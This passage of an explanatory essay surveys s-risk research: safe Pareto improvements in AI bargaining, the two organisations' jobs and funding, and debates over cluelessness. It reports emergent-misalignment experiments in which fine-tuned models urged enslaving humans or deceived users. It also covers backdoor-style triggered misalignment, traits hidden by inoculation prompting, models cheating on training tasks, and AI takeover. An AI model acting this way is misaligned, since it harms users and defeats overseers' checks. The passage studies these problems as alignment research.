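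Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees each AI less than that AI expects from the simulated war. When two AIs divide a resource worth 100, the worst efficient outcome for either is to surrender everything and get 0, but each expects 10 from war. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation cannot guarantee more than this worst efficient outcome, because an agent may believe it will do best by holding out for its ideal outcome.

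The guarantee matters when conflict is worse than surrender, for example when one side would set off a doomsday device. These may well be the most important cases for s-risks. But the guarantee covers only losses that the bargaining agents care about, so it doesn't protect third parties whose suffering the agents are indifferent to.

### Whether advanced AIs need help with this

An AI capable of fighting a catastrophic war could presumably think of SPIs itself. DiGiovanni agrees that AIs will probably use them without help, but worries that early AIs or their developers could remove the option by mistake. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. The developer could avoid this by allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach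 any humans. Early AIs might also make crude commitments that their more capable successors cannot undo.

If this reply is right, the work is worthwhile only if AIs are reasonably likely to make such mistakes and outsiders can prevent them. If AIs would use SPIs in 95% of dangerous conflicts anyway, even a perfect intervention would help only in the other 5%. Preventing those mistakes could still be valuable if the conflicts were terrible enough.

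CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, and to persuade AI companies to keep SPIs possible where this takes little effort. CLR acknowledges in its agenda that such interventions could have large unintended effects, which is one reason to look for clear mistakes in models' reasoning instead of trying to change how they bargain in general. Some CLR researchers doubt more generally whether anyone can judge the long-run effects of their actions.

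### Malicious traits in language models

SPIs work only if agents would rather avoid a destructive conflict, and sufficiently spiteful agents may not. Suppose each AI subtracts *k* times its rival's payoff from its own. A real war is worth 10 − 10*k* to each, and a simulated war is worth 50 − 50*k*. If *k* is below 1, both still prefer the simulation. If *k* is 2, the real war is worth −10 and the simulated one −50, so both prefer the real war.

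The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) used to focus its empirical research on measuring traits that could make conflict worse. It now studies how these traits arise and how to prevent them, and does the same for traits that could lead an AI to cause suffering outside any conflict. CLR describes a persona as a collection of traits that tend to occur together in the text a language model learns from. Training a model to show one of these traits may bring out the others. In a malicious persona, traits such as spite or sadism motivate the model to cause harm.

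The best-known evidence comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which CLR researchers worked on. The team fine-tuned models, training them further on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. When the team then asked the models about unrelated subjects, some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, malicious advice or deception. In a later paper in *Nature*, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

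A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the models did not become broadly misaligned. The team also trained models to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These models showed misalignment only when the trigger was present, so a test without it would have missed the problem.

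The training data need not contain anything harmful. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anders Cairns Woodruff fine-tuned models on statements of unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave misaligned answers an average of 15.9% of the time on the original study's evaluations. Further tests indicated that the unpopularity of the tastes caused the effect. This fits the idea of personas, since people who express unpopular tastes may also express other unusual or antisocial views in the text that models learn from.

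These experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in ways that developers don't expect, but not that a future AI is likely to cause vast suffering. The researchers chose the training data to study this effect, and the fine-tuned models still sometimes gave good answers. The percentages of misaligned answers also combine several kinds of bad behaviour. A model that gives dangerous advice or talks about ruling humanity need not have a stable desire to make anyone suffer, let alone keep that desire through further training and act on it with great power. The Center on Long-Term Risk has also investigated whether training models on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. This bears more directly on s-risks, but the Center said in its review of 2025 that it had not yet published the work.

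CLR researchers also helped to develop a possible remedy, inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the researchers added an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the training examples, then removed it before testing the model. In a simple demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters. When the training examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English when tested. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The same method reduced emergent misalignment.

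Later work found that the method can hide a trait without removing it. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, 2026) found that models can learn to show a trait only when the training prompt is present. This can suppress good traits as well as bad ones once the prompt is gone. Rewording the prompt during training brought back the good traits, but also some of the bad ones. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz et al., 2026) found that prompts similar to the training instruction could still bring out the unwanted trait. Training on some clearly safe examples with ordinary prompts largely solved this. For s-risks, a hidden trait may be little better than an open one, because an AI could encounter the prompt that triggers it after becoming powerful.

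### Jobs and funding

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) began in 2013 with volunteers and, according to its *Transparency* page, became independent of the Swiss Effective Altruism Foundation at the end of 2021. It depends on individual donors and a few institutions, including Macroscopic Ventures and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). A funding shortfall forced it to cut its budget in 2023.

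Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in January 2025, and Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over as managing director and research director. After Taylor left in August, Cook remained in charge and Warncke led the empirical research. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR asked for $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget. It planned to hire one to three empirical researchers, one conceptual researcher and a community coordinator.

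By November 2026, the *Team* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) listed six researchers, four doing empirical work and two doing conceptual work. Three other people handled management, community and operations, and four affiliates did research more independently. People usually seem to join through the summer fellowship, as Cook, DiGiovanni and Warncke are all former fellows. CLR took four fellows in 2025, from a record number of applications, and eight in 2026.

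Six of the eight fellows in 2026 worked on personas and only one on SPIs. In July, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that a lack of people was holding back the SPI work. CLR announced a four-week online course for possible recruits and said it planned to hire SPI researchers. Someone with a background in game theory, mathematics or philosophy may therefore add more there than by competing for a place on the persona team. Specialising in SPIs is still risky, because CLR is small and may not have a job for everyone who trains for it.

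The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and the Foresight Institute have also given grants for CLR's work on spite. Fellows have gone on to alignment organisations such as Redwood Research, so a summer spent on s-risks need not rule out a career in mainstream AI safety.

### How far the work differs from mainstream safety research

The persona programme now overlaps heavily with ordinary alignment research. OpenAI and Anthropic both followed up the work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting prevented the misalignment that can result when models learn to cheat on their training tasks. This is good news for reducing s-risks, but it weakens the argument that nobody else will do the work. Daniel Tan, a lead author on inoculation prompting, has been on sabbatical from CLR since May 2026 to work with an alignment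 team elsewhere, and may stay there.

The choice of traits to study remains distinctive. A company has commercial reasons to stop its models from cheating or insulting users, but less reason to ask which training methods would make a failed system sadistic instead of indifferent. CLR said in its summer update that it would narrow the programme to malevolent personas, which should reduce the overlap.

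The SPI programme differs more from mainstream work, but it too depends on people inside AI companies. CLR wants to reach the technical staff who make training and deployment decisions, many of whom know little about the theory. Without changing jobs, an alignment researcher at one of these companies could add good material about SPIs to a model's training data, or notice when a proposed safety rule would forbid surrogate goals.

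## The case for broader or nearer-term work

CLR's programmes focus on particular ways that advanced AI could cause vast suffering. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding, who founded the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) in 2020, share the concern about s-risks but favour a wider range of work. CRS's *Strategic plan* leaves open how best to influence transformative AI, because Baumann and Vinding are unsure whether, when and in what form it will arrive.

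### Baumann's three premises

Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, bases the case for prioritizing s-risks on three premises: longtermism, a suffering focus and a worst-case focus. A worst-case focus is the claim that preventing particularly bad outcomes is the most effective way to reduce future suffering. People can accept each premise to different degrees.

The argument for longtermism is that people's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live, and that far more beings will probably live in the future than are alive now. The main argument against it is that nobody can reliably predict how to help future beings. Later generations may undo what people do today, or be better placed to solve their own problems. Influence may also become diluted. If a billion times as many people have an equal say in the future, each person's share is a billion times smaller,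 which exactly cancels the larger stakes. Baumann replies that people alive now have more than an equal share, since they can influence their successors and not vice versa. He also suggests investing money until better opportunities arise, or trying to improve civilisation over the next century or two. Both suggestions assume there is enough time, but if AI transforms the world within a few years, the best opportunities may pass before anyone spends the savings.

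The suffering focus depends on facts as well as values, as Gloor also argues. Baumann adds that it is useful to compare the suffering an effort could prevent with the happiness it could create, and that these amounts may differ from how much of each the future contains. Factory farming grew rapidly without anyone needing to want animals to suffer, and something similar could happen to digital minds, although optimists can point out that technology makes it easier to get what people want without causing suffering. Values still matter a great deal. In an online question-and-answer session, Baumann guessed that someone with Baumann's factual beliefs and the values of the longtermist philosopher William MacAskill would probably not make s-risks a top priority.

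Gloor argues for a worst-case focus because astronomical suffering would be enormously worse than today's. But most expected suffering might come from futures that are only moderately bad. Suppose the worst futures have a 1% chance and contain 1,000 units of suffering, while moderately bad ones have a 50% chance and contain 10. The worst futures then account for 10 expected units and the moderately bad ones for 5. If the moderately bad futures contain 40 units instead, they account for 20. Baumann could not determine which futures account for more expected suffering, and supports a moderate focus on worst cases.

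Baumann finds all three premises plausible but open to doubt, and concludes that further s-risk work is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". Doubt about the premises is not enough to support that conclusion. If each premise independently had a 70% chance of being right, there would be about a 34% chance that all three were. Work that is 1,000 times as valuable when they hold would still be more than 300 times as valuable in expectation. To avoid this result, one has to doubt the factor of 1,000, and Baumann gives some reasons to do so. People easily become overconfident in an abstract story about the future, and they may overestimate their control over the future. Other biases work in the opposite direction, such as the tendency to prefer helping 10 out of 10 victims to helping 10 out of 100.

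### Risk factors and moral concern

Because s-risks are abstract, Baumann recommends looking for risk factors, which are conditions that make many bad outcomes more likely. High blood pressure, for example, is a risk factor for several diseases. Political polarisation is a risk factor for s-risks because a divided society may fail to agree on how to control a dangerous technology. Malevolent leaders are another. Baumann has written with David Althaus about reducing the risk from such leaders, and has studied electoral reform and political representation for future generations. These factors can make each other worse. A sadistic leader is more dangerous where institutions are too weak to resist, so better institutions help even if nobody can keep such people out of politics.

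Most moral views favour broader or nearer-term work, and it could do some good even if s-risks are very unlikely. Baumann has come to think that "x-risk vs s-risk" may be a false dichotomy, because there are many other ways to improve the long-term future.

CRS also promotes concern for beings without political power, including farmed and wild animals and possibly digital minds. Baumann's idea of success requires some concern for all sentient beings and reliable ways to compromise, but not that everyone adopt suffering-focused ethics. Cultivated meat, for example, could spare animals while letting people continue to eat meat.

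Gloor acknowledged in 2023 that social values may be easier to influence than AI systems, and that advocates need less technical training. But people's values, such as concern for animals, will shape the far future only if humans keep control of it. A 50% chance of a misaligned AI taking over would reduce the long-term value of advocacy by about half. If humans do keep control, advocacy complements alignment work, because it could make the people who control AI more compassionate. The more likely someone thinks alignment is to succeed, the more reason they have to work on the values of those people rather than the traits of AI systems.

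### Jobs and grants

CRS is even smaller than CLR, with seven staff in late 2025, equivalent to about five full-time employees (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025). Baumann, Vinding and Alistair Webster had just hired Ada Sevimli, Alistair Stewart, David Veldran and Zoe Roy-Stang. The budget had been about $125,000 a year, partly because one founder did not need a regular salary, and CRS expected to need at least $200,000 in 2026. All its money comes from individual donors, according to *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2025).

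The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) publishes essays and started a weekly newsletter in 2025. It planned to publish Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, a book that combines ethics with self-help, in early 2026. Much of its recent effort has gone into teaching. It scheduled its second six-week fellowship on s-risks for February 2026, and its free online course, *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics*, offered about 50 to 60 places in July and August. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundamentals Program* directs people to the CRS fellowship if they want to learn about s-risk work outside CLR's own areas.

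Baumann is also one of three managers of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, which makes grants to outside researchers. From January 2025 to March 2026, the fund listed only three grants, each worth $5,000 or less. They went to Anders Cairns Woodruff for work on emergent misalignment, Matt Hampton for modelling the conditions behind specific harmful scenarios, and Tim Parker for research on interactions between advanced AI agents. A larger grant in December 2024, closer to CRS's interests, gave Ali Ladak £18,000 to finish a doctorate on the moral psychology of animals and digital minds.

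With so few positions, most people who want to do this broader work will need a job elsewhere, such as at a university, in government or at an animal charity. Baumann has recommended Animal Ethics, the Good Food Institute and Wild Animal Initiative to donors who want something less abstract than s-risk research.

### Whether anyone can predictably reduce s-risks

Baumann thinks that if s-risk work is not worth doing, the most likely reasons are that s-risks are too improbable or too distant for anyone to do much about them yet. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, argues more generally that improving the future is much less tractable than ensuring humanity survives. There is little evidence about what changes long-term trajectories, and it is hard to find interventions that work across many of them. This objection applies to both moral advocacy and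 research on AI conflict.

Gloor also admitted in 2023 that to reduce s-risks, researchers must predict what happens after transformative AI has changed the world, and that forecasting research gives them only very brittle reasons to think they can. S-risk researchers also started from the theoretical possibility of terrible outcomes and then looked for ways they might happen. People who search for reasons to worry are likely to find some, and may overestimate how probable the worst scenarios are.

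Gloor replies that agents make parts of the future easier to predict. A thermostat keeps a room at the same temperature in all kinds of weather, so someone who sets it can predict the temperature without predicting the weather. Similarly, an AI that protects its goals may still pursue them thousands of years later, in circumstances that nobody today can foresee. Researchers who influence its goals or how it makes decisions could therefore have a lasting effect.

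This makes it plausible that an influence would last, but researchers must still know which traits make s-risks less likely and how to instil them. An absence of spite seems a safe choice, but it is harder to know whether a policy on commitments, for example, will prevent conflict or provoke it. The experiments on emergent misalignment also show how easily training can have unintended effects, and an AI that preserves its goals will preserve any mistakes in them.

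Another worry is that tiny probabilities of vast suffering will dominate every decision. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward later. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward gives handing over the wallet the higher expected value. In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst*, Baumann asks whether the more speculative s-risk scenarios come close to Pascal's mugging, and accepts that a careful person might decide s-risks are not a top priority.

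Suppose one career will certainly prevent 1,000 units of suffering, and another has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing 10<sup>15</sup> units. The second career prevents a million units in expectation. If the true chance is one in ten trillion, the expected value is only 100 units, and the first career is better. No one could tell these two probabilities apart using the available evidence.

As Max Daniel argued, s-risks themselves may not be that improbable. The chance that one researcher makes the difference could still be tiny, but the same is true of alignment researchers. S-risk researchers face a further difficulty if they cannot tell whether their work is more likely to help or harm.

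### Bracketing the effects nobody can judge

Philosophers call this difficulty cluelessness, which means being unable to judge, except arbitrarily, whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make decisions despite it. The paper uses an example from *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019), in which a donor must choose between a charity that protects children from malaria and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. Saving lives seems far more valuable, but it could increase the population, which might speed up economic development or use up resources. These effects could matter much more than the donation's immediate benefits.

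Kollin and colleagues represent the donor's uncertainty with a range of probabilities. Suppose saving a child is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they do not. If the donor grants the wish, the probability that resources run out is 30%, so the total expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor prevents malaria, the probability could be anywhere from 30% to 80%. At 30% the total is 10 − 30 + 35 = 15, and at 80% it is 10 − 80 + 10 = −60. One option is better overall only if no probability in the range makes it worse. Preventing malaria is better than granting the wish at 30% but worse at 80%, so the donor is clueless about which has the higher total and may choose either charity.

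Under bracketing, the donor sets aside future generations because it is unclear which option is better for them. The donor then compares only the effects on the two children, and saving one child's life is worth more than granting the other's wish.

The simplest version, which would set aside each individual for whom the better option is unclear, can go badly wrong. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 and gives 10 to either Ben or Cal. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cal would get nothing under A. If nobody has any idea who that will be, it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Cal. Setting both aside leaves only Ann, who does better under A, even though B always produces a total of 20 and A a total of 11.

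Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest group is all three people, so this version favours B. Sometimes there are several such groups, none of which can be enlarged without making the comparison unclear. If they favour different options, bracketing gives no answer.

The main objection to bracketing is that it can rank options in a circle. In the following case, nobody has any idea how likely it is to rain.

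| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 2, Ben 10 |
| B | Ann 1, Ben 20 | Ann 1, Ben 2 |
| C | Ann 0, Ben 10 | Ann 0, Ben 20 |

It is unclear whether A or B is better for Ben or produces the larger total, so the comparison depends on which is better for Ann, and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But C produces a larger total than A whatever the weather, so C beats A.

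Someone with such preferences might give up value for nothing. Imagine a person who has A and can swap it for a slightly worse version of A, which ends the trading. If they decline, they will be offered B, and then C if they refuse B. They foresee that they would take B, since they prefer it to C. Because they rank even the worse version of A above B, they accept the swap, although they could have kept A by refusing every offer.

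Kollin and colleagues reply that people should judge whole plans, first ruling out any plan that is clearly worse overall than another available plan. The person in the example could refuse B and then take C, which is better than A in any weather and so better than the worse version too. That rules out the bad swap, and the person uses bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. Kollin and colleagues are not confident that this rule is the best one. It may not recommend gathering information that would show which effects one can judge. Rules that ignore very small probabilities can also produce circular rankings, so they do not easily solve Pascal's mugging.

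### What bracketing would mean for a suffering-focused researcher

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work, because people can usually judge immediate effects better than distant ones. Three of the four authors, including CLR's former director Clifton, listed CLR as their affiliation.

A hypothetical researcher could either prevent 10 units of suffering by improving conditions on farms or work on s-risks. For beings in the far future, the s-risk work might turn out anywhere from 1,000 units better than the farm work to 1,000 units worse. Under bracketing, the researcher sets those beings aside and helps the farmed animals. If the range ran from 20 to 1,000 units better, the s-risk work would be better overall, despite the 10 units of suffering it would leave on farms. If the range ran from 5 to 1,000 units better, bracketing would give no answer, because the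 total would be unclear and the farm work would be better for the farmed animals but worse for the future beings.

The dispute is therefore about how wide the range should be. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think that no reasonable range would be wide enough to undermine longtermism. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident. They accept that some events, including the creation of a powerful AI with lasting goals, could fix the course of the distant future. But knowing which of these events would be good is not enough to know which actions would make them more likely. Even drawing attention to a catastrophic risk could backfire by giving malicious people ideas. This objection directly challenges Gloor's argument about lasting AI goals, and it applies to CRS's advocacy if the aim is to change the far future.

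Near-term work can raise the same difficulty. If people eat less meat, fewer animals suffer on farms, but more land may return to the wild, where many other animals suffer. A researcher who cannot tell which effect is larger may find that the effects on farmed animals support one choice and the effects on wild animals support another. Improving conditions for existing farmed animals would be easier to defend than shrinking the farming industry, because it changes land use less.

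In 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it aimed to find interventions that look net-positive even after accounting for deep uncertainty about the long-term future. If the whole range of an intervention's effects were good, researchers would not need to set the far future aside. CLR regards safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) as unusually robust, but a suffering-focused researcher must also consider how promoting them would affect beings who aren't party to the bargain.
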